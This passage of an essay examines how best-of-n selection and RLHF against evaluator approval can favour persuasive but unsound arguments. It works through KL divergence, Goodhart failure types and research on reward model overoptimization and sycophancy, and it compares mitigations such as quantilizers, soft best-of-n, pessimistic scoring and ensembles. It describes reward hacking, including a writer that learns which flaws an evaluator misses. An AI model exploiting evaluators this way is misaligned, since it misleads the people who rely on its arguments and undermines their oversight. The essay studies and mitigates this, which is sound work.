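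Correction may also come too late, because developers can train a model on an evaluator's scores within days or weeks. By the time a critic has persuaded the profession that a style of argument is defective, a model may have learned the style, written thousands of examples of it and helped to train its successor. Nobody had trained the judgement of Gettier's readers on the arguments he attacked. But if the critics are themselves models trained on the same evaluators' approval, they are likely to miss the same flaws as the models that wrote the arguments.

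## How the strength of selection changes what gets selected

Light and heavy selection may favour different kinds of argument, even if the evaluator's tastes never change. Light selection can remove bad drafts, while heavy selection can pick out the rare draft that the evaluator badly overrates. Whether this happens depends on how soundness and persuasiveness vary across the drafts a model writes.

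### Best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to the same question, an evaluator or a reward model scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change. The only setting is n, which makes the method convenient for studying how the amount of selection affects the results.

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by KL divergence, which increases as selection moves the outputs further from what the model would write without it. Each draft has one probability of being the output under selection and another of being written by the model in a single attempt. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the selected drafts, and is measured in nats.

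For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank everything the model might write by approval, and let u be the fraction of drafts that score no higher than a given one, so that u is 0.5 for a middling draft and close to 1 for a top scorer. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below u only if all n drafts do, which has probability u^n, so selection multiplies the chance of getting a draft at u by n·u^(n−1). Among the winners, ln u averages −1/n, and therefore

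KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With n = 16, selection makes a top-scoring draft almost 16 times as likely and a draft with the median score about 2,000 times less likely. The formula is exact if no two drafts tie and the evaluator always gives the same draft the same score. Otherwise, it is an upper bound.

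The formula does not depend on the quality of the evaluator. Any fixed score that ranks the drafts without ties produces the same KL divergence, whether it tracks soundness or the frequency of the letter e. KL divergence measures the amount of selection, so the benefit of that selection has to be assessed separately.

### Approval as soundness plus persuasiveness

Suppose a draft's approval A is its soundness S plus its persuasiveness P, each measured from the average of the model's drafts. Both are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for soundness and 3 for persuasiveness. These invented numbers describe an evaluator whose scores depend mostly on persuasiveness.

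If S and P are independent, the variance of approval is 1 + 9 = 10 and its standard deviation is about 3.16. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's approval is about 5.6 above average. Soundness accounts for a tenth of the variance, so it accounts for a tenth of this gain, about 0.56, and persuasiveness accounts for the other 5.0.

So selection still improves soundness even with this poor evaluator, but very inefficiently. An evaluator who responded to soundness alone would need to choose among four drafts to raise it by one standard deviation, while this one needs roughly 750.

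Her score for the winner also greatly overstates how good it is. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's worth. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) uses the same term for best-of-n. Scoring the winner again exposes an overestimate that comes from random error, but not one that comes from the evaluator's stable taste for smooth writing, because she gives the winner the same high score the second time.

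Independence is a generous assumption. Admitting a weak spot makes a draft sounder and costs it approval, as with the plain draft about happy people, and that pushes the correlation between S and P below zero. Clear writing may push it the other way, if clarity both pleases readers and helps the writer avoid mistakes. For normal variables with correlation ρ, the average change in soundness under best-of-16 is

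1.77 × Cov(S, A) / (standard deviation of A), where Cov(S, A) = Var(S) + Cov(S, P) = 1 + 3ρ.

The change is negative when 1 + 3ρ is negative, that is, when the correlation is below −1/3.

| Correlation of S and P | Change in soundness | Change in persuasiveness | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.22 | +5.1 | +6.4 |
| 0 | +0.56 | +5.0 | +5.6 |
| −1/3 | 0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | +5.0 | +4.7 |

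Approval rises by a similar amount in every row, so an evaluator who sees only her own scores has no good way to tell whether the first row or the last describes her situation.

In general, selection on approval lowers average soundness only if the correlation between soundness and persuasiveness is below −σ_S/σ_P, where σ_S and σ_P are their standard deviations. If persuasiveness varies less than soundness, this threshold is below −1, so selection can't lower average soundness. If a model's drafts are all about equally sound but differ a good deal in style, the threshold is close to zero, and a slight negative correlation is enough. A model could reach this point by improving until it stops producing bad drafts, because the evaluator would then have little to select on except style.

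Training can produce a similar shift. When RLHF penalizes drift by KL divergence, the ideal solution multiplies each draft's probability by e^(βA), where a larger β means stronger optimization. In the normal model, this raises average approval by √(2·KL) standard deviations. At 1.84 nats, the increase is 1.92 standard deviations, slightly more than the 1.77 from best-of-16. Soundness again changes in proportion to Cov(S, A), so stronger selection increases the size of the gain or loss but never changes its direction.

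### When light and heavy selection disagree

That last property depends on the normal distribution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive conditions that hold for other distributions too. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed or implied, but their theorems cover any bounded feature of an answer. Under weak optimization, the feature becomes more common if it covaries positively with the reward across the original model's answers to a question, averaged over questions. With lack of soundness as the feature and approval as the reward, this is the condition just derived, Cov(S, A) < 0, except that normal variables are unbounded.

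Under stronger optimization, the two conditions differ. Shapira and colleagues replace the reward r in the covariance with e^(βr) for training and with u^(n−1) for best-of-n, where u is the reward's rank, defined above. Both expressions give more weight to the highest-scoring answers as optimization gets stronger, so a few extreme answers can reverse the direction of the effect.

In an invented example, half of a model's drafts are sound and score 60 each. Of the other half, which are flawed, 99 in 100 score 50, but one in 100 has a flaw that strongly appeals to the evaluator and scores 90. The flawed drafts average 50.4, well below the sound ones, so a developer who compared averages would conclude that the evaluator is judging the drafts well.

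| Drafts per question | Chance that the winner is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 7 | 4% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

Up to seven drafts, selection removes ordinary flawed work. Beyond that, it mostly makes a 90-point draft more likely to turn up.

Shapira and colleagues tested their condition on factual questions where a user has suggested a wrong answer. They had a model write 64 answers per question that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When they ran best-of-n with a different model, sycophancy rose with n on the questions where endorsing answers scored higher and fell where correcting answers did. Selecting with a single reward model can therefore make answers worse on some questions and better on others, and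 an average over all questions may hide this difference.

They also trace the reward gap to the choices of the people who compare answers. The gap depends on the average log-odds of those choices, so a few pairs in which people overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer the agreeing answer.

### Heavy-tailed persuasiveness

The 90-point drafts are a mild case of a problem that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses in the limit. A quantity has a heavy tail if, as x grows, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is a familiar example. Height is roughly normally distributed, so it has a light tail.

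Kwa and colleagues model a proxy as the true value plus an independent error, and study how the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, that average rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a much thinner one, the average returns to its level before selection. In that second case, selecting more strongly for approval keeps raising approval, but the selected drafts are on average no sounder than a random draft.

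When soundness and persuasiveness are both normally distributed, a high total usually means that both were above average. When persuasiveness has a heavy tail, a very high total nearly always comes from extreme persuasiveness, which carries no information about soundness.

If soundness and persuasiveness are independent, though, choosing drafts by approval can't make them less sound on average than unselected drafts, whatever the tails of the two distributions look like. This is because, at any given level of persuasiveness, a sounder draft is at least as likely to be chosen.

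A heavy tail also undermines the KL penalty. Suppose the chance of persuasiveness exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Then one draft in a million scores above 1,000, and those drafts average 2,000. A model that wrote such a draft once in 200 attempts would raise its average approval by about 10, nearly twice the gain from best-of-16 in the normal model, with a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They add that training won't necessarily find these solutions and more likely ends up elsewhere.

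They also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for text written by a chat model were close to normal. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings of words, but these were so improbable that using the best one just 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. Nobody has run the equivalent test on philosophers. A human evaluator who marks out of 100 can't produce the limiting result, because her scores are bounded, but that bound didn't prevent the damage done by the 90-point drafts.

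### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted failures of proxies into four kinds in 2018, and the cases above fit their scheme only partly. *Regressional* failure occurs in the model with independent normal variables. Because the proxy contains noise, selection partly favors noise, and the selected item is worse than its proxy score suggests, though not worse than average.

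In *extremal* failure, the proxy works over the ordinary range but fails outside it, as with the 90-point drafts. Failure from heavy-tailed error is harder to classify, because it results from selection on noise, like regressional failure, but appears only at the extremes.

*Causal* failure occurs when a proxy correlates with its target but does not produce it. Among human philosophers, skill may lead to both sound arguments and careful signposting. Having a model add signposts does not then make its arguments sounder. This may be how a correlation that is positive among human authors becomes negative among one model's drafts. If the correlation between S and P is −0.5, approval is a bad proxy from the start, and people trust it only because it worked well for other writers.

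In the fourth kind, *adversarial*, the writer manipulates the proxy, for instance by working out which flaws a particular evaluator tends to miss. A fixed distribution of S and P doesn't represent this well, because the writer chooses P in response to the evaluator.

### Experiments with a stand-in for the truth

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how the score on the true target changes as selection gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its scores gold. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, usually on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a GPT-3 model against the smaller reward models and scored the results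 with the gold model.

Gold scores generally rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 drafts, and vanish at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts. Gao and colleagues chose the formula based on runs with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted a run with up to 60,000.

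Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger writing model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get similar results, so the same KL divergence can mean different amounts of effective selection under the two methods. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

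"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall described by α mostly to regressional failure, and the eventual decline described by β mostly to extremal failure. For independent normal noise, it derives the same rule as the model above, in which the gain is divided between target and noise in proportion to their variances. Under that rule the gold score would never have fallen, so the decline must have another cause. The paper expresses doubt that its models were capable of adversarial strategies and cautions against extrapolating to models that are.

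Some methods train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. For these methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact form may not mean much.

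Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found the rise and fall on school mathematics problems, where the target is the correct answer instead of another model's opinion. They also proved a limit on every method of selection. Suppose a reward model's typical error on ordinary drafts is ε, and the best policy makes its preferred drafts C times as likely as before. Then, for C of at least 16, there are cases in which any method falls short of that policy by at least ¼·ε·√C. If the error is 0.05 and excellent drafts turn up once in a hundred attempts, the shortfall can be 0.125. An evaluator's accuracy on typical drafts is therefore a poor guide to her accuracy on the rare ones that strong selection finds.

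How much selection a reward model can support also depends on how many comparisons it was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and drew up to 8,192 drafts per question. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison is relevant to the question, 500 times as many comparisons raise the maximum gain by about 37%. The measured peaks fit this well, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fits about as well as its square root. The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but real scores may not be, especially in the tails that strong selection reaches.

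In most of these experiments, the gold standard is itself a model of approval, so they measure the gap between a reward model and the evaluator it imitates. Gao and colleagues state that their setting excludes the gap between the evaluator's labels and what people actually want. This second gap matters for philosophy because it is harder to notice. People eventually dislike output damaged by a reward model's errors, but if the evaluators' taste is at fault, people's approval keeps rising while soundness falls.

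### Does soundness peak only once?

A user who knew that soundness rises to one peak and then declines could in principle stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, its average under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. The four possible patterns are steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. The example with the 90-point drafts follows the third pattern.

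The theorem is too general as stated. One counterexample is a true reward of 1 for drafts ranked between the 50th and 80th percentile of approval and for those in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is 0.31 for a single draft, rises to 0.42 for the best of 3, falls to 0.18 for the best of 15 and rises again to 0.63 for the best of 100. The theorem does hold if true reward has at most one peak or one dip along the approval ranking.

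That condition may well fail for philosophical arguments. Evaluators might favor soundness among weak drafts, empty polish among good ones, and soundness again among the very best, where only an excellent argument impresses them. Someone who stopped at the first sign of decline would miss the second rise, but might not reach it by continuing either. Khalaf and colleagues' procedure for choosing n needs a sample of drafts with known true rewards, which philosophers would first have to supply.

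### Soundness as a single number

All of these results assume that soundness is a numerical quantity. One draft about happy people might have plausible premises that don't entail its conclusion, while another might be valid but rest on a premise that many readers reject. Philosophers who agree on this description may still disagree about which draft is sounder, and there may be no fact that settles it. In that case, "average soundness rose by 0.56" has no definite meaning, and neither does a correlation below −1/3.

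Part of the analysis still holds if separate features replace S. Shapira and colleagues' conditions apply to any bounded feature, including whether a draft uses "better for" in two senses or misstates an opponent's view. If drafts that equivocate tend to get higher scores, light selection will make them more common, whatever one thinks about soundness overall. The effect is largest when about half of a model's drafts have the feature and disappears when all or none do. Selection might reduce misquotation while increasing equivocation, and someone would then have to judge whether the trade was worth it.

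Adding S and P is also doubtful, because a philosophical draft is often persuasive because it hides a particular flaw. A confident transition misleads only when the argument is invalid, so its effect on approval depends on the soundness of what it connects.

Training also changes the distribution of drafts, whereas best-of-n leaves it fixed. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, training changed the model's arguments. A correlation measured on drafts written before training may therefore not hold for drafts written after it.

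## Selecting less: single drafts, random choice and cautious scoring

A team that worries about persuasive but unsound arguments can select less, either by publishing the model's first draft or by choosing at random among good drafts. It can also keep strong selection but distrust the highest scores.

To compare the options, suppose that 1% of a model's drafts are flawed but so persuasive that they always score highest. Another 5% are excellent and score just below them, and the remaining 94% are ordinary. (These numbers are invented.)

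| How the project chooses | Chance of a flawed draft | Chance of an excellent draft |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, no selection | 1% | 5% |
| At random from the half that pass a screen | 2% | 10% |
| At random from the top 10% | 10% | 50% |
| At random from the top 6% | 17% | 83% |
| Best of 16 | 15% | 48% |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 36% |

### One draft, or one that passes a screen

The top-scoring draft of 16 is flawed whenever at least one of the 16 is, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. A single draft is flawed only 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. But a single draft is also excellent only 5% of the time.

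A slightly stronger method is to reject drafts with clear failures, such as misquotations or logical errors, and publish the first one that passes. This is the same as choosing at random among the drafts that would pass. If half of all drafts would pass, each of those becomes twice as likely to be published, so the chance of publishing a flawed draft can at most double.

The screen must cover only defects that are easy to confirm. An evaluator who also rejects drafts that leave her unconvinced is selecting on approval again. Sending a rejected draft back with comments is also risky, because it rewards hiding the defect as much as removing it.

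### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of always taking the highest. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), her main result is that with q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times that of choosing without regard to score, and with q = 0.01, at most 100 times.

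The proof is short. Let D(a) be the probability that the model writes draft a in a single attempt. A quantilizer gives drafts in the top fraction a probability of D(a)/q and gives drafts below it zero. If c(a) is the harm that draft a would do, and no draft has negative harm, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of an unselected draft,

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. Nobody needs to know which drafts are harmful or why. In the example, flawed drafts make up 1% of the total and all fall in the top 10%, so the bound is reached exactly and the chance of a flawed draft is 10%.

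Best-of-n has a similar limit. The winner is one of n drafts, so no draft can become more than n times as likely, and best-of-16 multiplies expected harm by at most 16. But Taylor showed that, among methods with the same limit, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score. Choosing at random from the top 6% has a limit of about 17, yet it produces an excellent draft 83% of the time, compared with 48% for best-of-16. The difference arises because 37% of batches of 16 contain neither a flawed nor an excellent draft.

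GreaterWrong's reference page *Quantilization* presents the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. For an AI that acts in the world, it may be hard to specify what counts as an ordinary action. Choosing between drafts is much simpler. A system can generate 100 drafts, take the 10 with the highest scores and pick one of them at random. No draft then becomes more than 10 times as likely as in a single attempt. Picking at random from the top 100 of 1,000 drafts keeps that limit at 10 times, whereas always picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 raises it to 1,000 times.

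The guarantee doesn't limit flaws that are already common. If 20% of the model's ordinary drafts equivocate, a limit of 10 times 20% rules nothing out. MIRI mentions that repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose an argument has three parts, and a particular equivocation works only if each part is worded in a certain way. Someone who picks each part separately from its top 10% can make each wording 10 times as likely and the combination 1,000 times as likely, so it is safer to select whole arguments.

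A bound on harm also differs from a bound on how good the chosen argument will be. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out when the second kind holds. Suppose evaluators overrate the model's drafts by k points on average and never underrate any draft by more than c points. Then

expected soundness ≥ expected approval − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q.

If the only errors are that 1% of drafts score 50 points too high, k is 0.5 and c is 0. With q = 0.1, the chosen draft's soundness is then on average at most 5 points below its approval. But if evaluators can also mark a sound draft down by 10 points because it admits a weak spot, the last term subtracts another 90 points, which makes the guarantee worthless on a 100-point scale. Carey shows that when errors in both directions have no limit, only an unselected draft keeps any guarantee.

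Carey also tried quantilizers in three simple computer games, where the score given to the program differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated robot had to hop forwards, but the program was rewarded for leaning forwards. In all three games, agents trained to maximize the flawed score got high scores but did badly at the real task. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than those agents. In the hopping game they also clearly beat an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but in the other two games they did somewhat worse than that agent. A philosophy project should therefore compare any quantilizer with an unselected draft as well as with best-of-n.

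### Soft best-of-n

*Soft best-of-n* draws n drafts and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. Each draft's chance is proportional to e^(λr), where r is its score. When λ is 0, all n drafts have the same chance, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Suppose the flawed drafts score 90 and the others score 60. In a batch of 16 that contains one flawed draft, best-of-16 always picks it, but soft best-of-16 with λ = 0.05 picks it only 23% of the time. Over all batches, the chance of publishing a flawed draft falls from 15% to about 4%.

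Soft best-of-n also has a limit that does not depend on the number of drafts. If scores range over R points, selection can make a draft at most e^(λR) times as likely. With scores out of 100 and λ = 0.02, the limit is about 7.4. But with λ this small, a draft that scores 10 points higher than another is only 22% more likely to be chosen.

### KL penalties in training

The KL penalty in RLHF limits a model's average drift, but only loosely limits how much more common rare drafts can become. Raising the share of flawed drafts from 1% to 15% takes only about 0.28 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-16 sampling uses 1.84 nats, and if training used that much solely to make flawed drafts more common, their share would rise to about 55%.

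If β is the strength of the penalty and r is a draft's score, the ideal solution multiplies each draft's probability by a number proportional to e^(r/β). Huang and colleagues point out that this multiplier can be exponentially large. If flawed drafts score 90 and the rest score 60, the model writes flawed drafts 17% of the time when β is 10 points and 80% of the time when β is 5. Whoever sets β would have to know how much higher the flawed drafts score than the rest.

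Training over many rounds makes the problem worse because each round starts from the model the last one produced. Suppose developers have a model write a large batch of drafts, train it to imitate the half with the highest scores, and repeat. Each round is a quantilizer with q = 0.5, which can at most double the share of flawed drafts. If the share grows as fast as that limit allows, it rises from 1% to 64% in six rounds and reaches 100% in the seventh. Best-of-n doesn't compound in this way as long as all n drafts come from the original model. Training can also produce styles of argument that the original model would almost never have written, and a limit set as a multiple of the original model's probabilities doesn't restrain a model whose probabilities have already changed.

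A stronger penalty slows this process, much as stopping earlier would, but it gives little protection if persuasiveness has the kind of heavy tail that Kwa and colleagues analysed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that whether optimizing a measure backfires depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. So a KL penalty can limit a model's average change, but it cannot by itself guarantee that a rare kind of bad argument stays rare.

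### Finding the best amount of selection

Khalaf and colleagues designed an algorithm, HedgeTune, to find the amount of selection at which soundness peaks. Someone first collects a set of drafts with both proxy scores and true scores. The algorithm converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1 and estimates the average true score t(u) at each rank. For best-of-n, it then looks for the n at which

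∫ t(u)·(1 + n ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The left side is the rate at which the average true score changes as n grows, so at this n a little more selection neither helps nor hurts. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that rank and true score have zero covariance among the selected drafts. The method relies on a single turning point, which the shape of t(u) does not always guarantee.

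Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and altered the proxy so that it ranked the top few per cent in the wrong order. When the top 5% were misranked, soft best-of-n with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% in true reward, starting at about 50 drafts. They also tested 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, using small reward models as proxies and a larger one to measure true reward. Soft best-of-n reached the peak in true reward and avoided the fall after it. Where the proxy was at odds with true reward throughout, the best λ was 0, which means choosing at random.

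Where gold labels are unavailable, Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger model as the judge, which is reasonable if that model is expensive but accurate. In philosophy, though, the judge's scores are another form of approval. If the judge gives high scores to the same smooth transitions as the evaluators do, HedgeTune will recommend more selection where it does harm.

### Penalizing extreme changes

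Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a few drafts become far more likely. The new rule multiplies a draft's probability by (r − t)/β, or by zero if its score r is below the threshold t, where t is chosen so that the multipliers average 1 over the model's drafts. Above t, the multiplier rises linearly with the score, not exponentially as it does with the KL penalty.

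With the flawed drafts scored at 90 and the rest at 60, the flawed share under the chi-squared penalty rises from 1% to about 4% when β is 10 points, and to about 7% when β is 5. The KL penalty gave 17% and 80% for the same values of β. The same β isn't equally strict under both penalties, but halving it increases the flawed share far less under chi-squared.

The algorithm needs no training. It draws N drafts to estimate the threshold, then goes through drafts one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier. The first accepted draft is the output. Drawing more drafts approximates the same rule more closely, so Huang and colleagues can prove that, with β fixed, performance will not fall below a certain level however large N becomes. They call the method *pessimistic* because it assumes that high scores on rare drafts may be mistakes.

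The pessimistic method was tested on questions with known answers in school mathematics, harder mathematics and chemistry, using four reward models. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, with the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 drafts per question, the better method depended on the reward model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the benchmarks were too small to be statistically significant.

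These results also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use the best β for each case, and picking it required knowing the correct answers. In theory, the right β depends on the reward model's typical error and on how rare good drafts are, and the people running a philosophy project know neither.

### Penalizing unfamiliar drafts

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that limiting the overall change is too conservative, because it holds back every unusual draft, including good ones. They lower the scores of individual drafts instead. A reward model turns a draft into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict those numbers, using ordinary drafts. It predicts badly when a draft is unlike those it has seen, so the size of its error shows how unfamiliar the draft is. The method, which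 they call *caution*, then picks the draft with the highest

score − λ × prediction error.

They trained the predictor on GSM8K questions and sampled up to 512 draft answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of drafts and at 512 drafts.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
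| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined method lost 1.5 points from its peak, while the reward model alone lost 7.7. On the other two benchmarks, which are harder and unlike the predictor's training data, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked better. When an evaluator is bad enough, familiarity can therefore be a better guide than the evaluator's approval, even though it doesn't measure quality.

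One of Yu and colleagues' examples suggests why caution works on these tasks. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and cautious scoring moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer about hamsters and guinea pigs went from 976th to first. The wrong answer had also ignored the required format, which Yu and colleagues think is probably why it looked unfamiliar. In school mathematics, answers that follow the usual format are more likely to be correct.

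This is much less likely to hold in philosophy. Equivocation on "better for" is common in ordinary writing, so the smooth draft about happy people would score as familiar on a predictor trained on ordinary drafts. The plain draft, which separates two senses of the phrase, might score as less familiar, and an original argument would probably score as less familiar still. Cautious scoring protects against errors that appear only in unusual drafts, so it would miss many of the errors that worry philosophers, which are common in ordinary writing.

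The predictor needs only prompts and the model's own answers, not gold labels. But Yu and colleagues compared values of λ by the accuracy they produced, and measuring accuracy does require gold labels. On GSM8K, values between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best, and they expect less reliable reward models to need larger values. A philosophy project could borrow a value from mathematics but would have no evidence that it suits philosophy.

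### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each draft with several reward models, for example ones trained on different samples of people's choices. The project can use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Suppose five models each give a plain draft 60, while a strange draft gets 90 from one model and 50 from the other four. The strange draft wins if only the model that gave it 90 is used, but it loses if the lowest score counts.

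Now suppose all five score the smooth draft 80 because they were trained on the choices of people who liked smooth writing. The lowest score is still 80, and the smooth draft wins. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of a 2023 paper, which Huang and colleagues cite, that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Computing disagreement between ensemble members doesn't require gold labels, but choosing how heavily to penalize it may. In philosophy, the members should differ in more than their training sample. A defender of the total view, a defender of person-affecting views and a logician with no opinion about either are more likely to make different mistakes than three reward models trained on the same evaluators. Using the lowest of their scores would tend to favour arguments that nobody objects to, so careful but timid work may beat a strong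 argument for an unpopular view.

### Choosing a setting without gold labels

A project without gold labels can't find the best setting for any of these methods. It can still set a limit on how much more likely a method makes any draft, then choose a setting that stays within that limit. The last column below shows settings that make no draft more than 5 times as likely, for scores out of 100 with an average of 60.

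| Method | What the best setting depends on | Setting for a multiplier of at most 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, with or without caution or an ensemble | How soundness changes with the final score | n = 5 |
| Quantilizer | How common flawed drafts are and where they rank | q = 0.2 |
| Soft best-of-n | How soundness changes with approval | λ = 0.016, for any n |
| Chi-squared pessimism | The evaluator's typical error and the rarity of good drafts | β = 10 |

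To turn the multiplier into a risk, the project needs a rough estimate of how many unselected drafts are flawed. Experts could study 100 random drafts at length. If they found no serious flaws, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of unselected drafts contain a serious flaw they would notice. A multiplier of 5 would raise that upper limit to about 15% for selected drafts. Neither figure includes flaws that the experts can't see.

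Random drafts are the wrong ones to study if the experts also want to correct an evaluator's scores, because a judge can be right about typical outputs and still overrate a few rare ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) examines which outputs experts should label before developers train on a judge's scores. Its proofs tie the loss to how well the labelled examples cover the models that training might produce. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, labelling samples from the model itself left the problem in place, while labelling "envelope" samples, chosen for wider coverage, reduced it. For philosophy, this suggests that experts should study some of the drafts that heavy selection would pick, even if the project never intends to select that heavily.

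### Selection that remains after a ban on best-of-n

A project that forbids best-of-n can still select heavily for approval, because most chat models have already been trained with RLHF and even their first drafts reflect what earlier evaluators liked. If that training raised the share of flawed drafts from 1% to 20%, an unselected draft would still be flawed 20% of the time.

This undermines the usual case for staying close to the model's ordinary behaviour. The intuition for that case, from *When to use quantilization*, is that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't leave out mistakes she often makes herself. The argument assumes that the ordinary behaviour comes from people who were mostly trying to do the task well. But training on approval has already moved the model away from how those people behave and towards whatever evaluators failed to penalize.

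Users also select when they regenerate answers they dislike and copy the best of several into their essays. Editors then choose among the essays. If each of ten authors keeps the best of four drafts and an editor with similar taste publishes one of the ten, the result is the best of 40. The chance of a flawed draft then rises from 1% to 33%, even though every author could sincerely say they had selected only lightly.

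Researchers may also try twenty prompts and keep the one whose drafts they like most, or save several versions of a model during training and release the one that evaluators prefer. Either choice affects every later draft. If the chosen prompt tells the model to write with confidence, picking one of its drafts at random doesn't remove the effect of that instruction.

To estimate the total, a project should log:

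- the model version, and what its developers have disclosed about training on human or model feedback
- every prompt and saved version that someone tried, with its scores and the reason for the choice
- every draft, including discarded ones, and who discarded it
- the number of pieces submitted for each one published
- at least one random, unselected draft for each question, kept for comparison.

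The random drafts allow a check on the rest. Evaluators who don't know which draft is which can score each published draft alongside fresh drafts from the original model, and the project can work out where it ranks. The best of n has an average rank of n/(n + 1), so an average rank of u suggests about as much selection as best-of-n with

n = u/(1 − u).

An average rank of 0.9, for example, corresponds to best-of-9. If the log records only two drafts per question, most of the selection happened somewhere else. If evaluators' scores vary from day to day, u will move towards the middle, so the estimate is probably too low. It also misses any selection that went into the original model, unless the project can get drafts from a version without feedback training. A high rank shows only that selection was strong, since published drafts may rank highly because they are better.

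### When weaker arguments are worth accepting

Whether to give up good arguments to avoid bad ones depends on what each is worth. Suppose an excellent argument is worth 1 unit, an ordinary one nothing, and a flawed one does 2 units of harm. Moderate selection then has the highest value. A draft from the top 10% is worth 0.30 on average, compared with 0.18 for the best of 16, 0.03 for a single draft and −0.90 for the best of 100. If a flawed argument does 4 units of harm, a draft from the top 10% is still the best option, at 0.10, while the best of 16 also becomes a loss.

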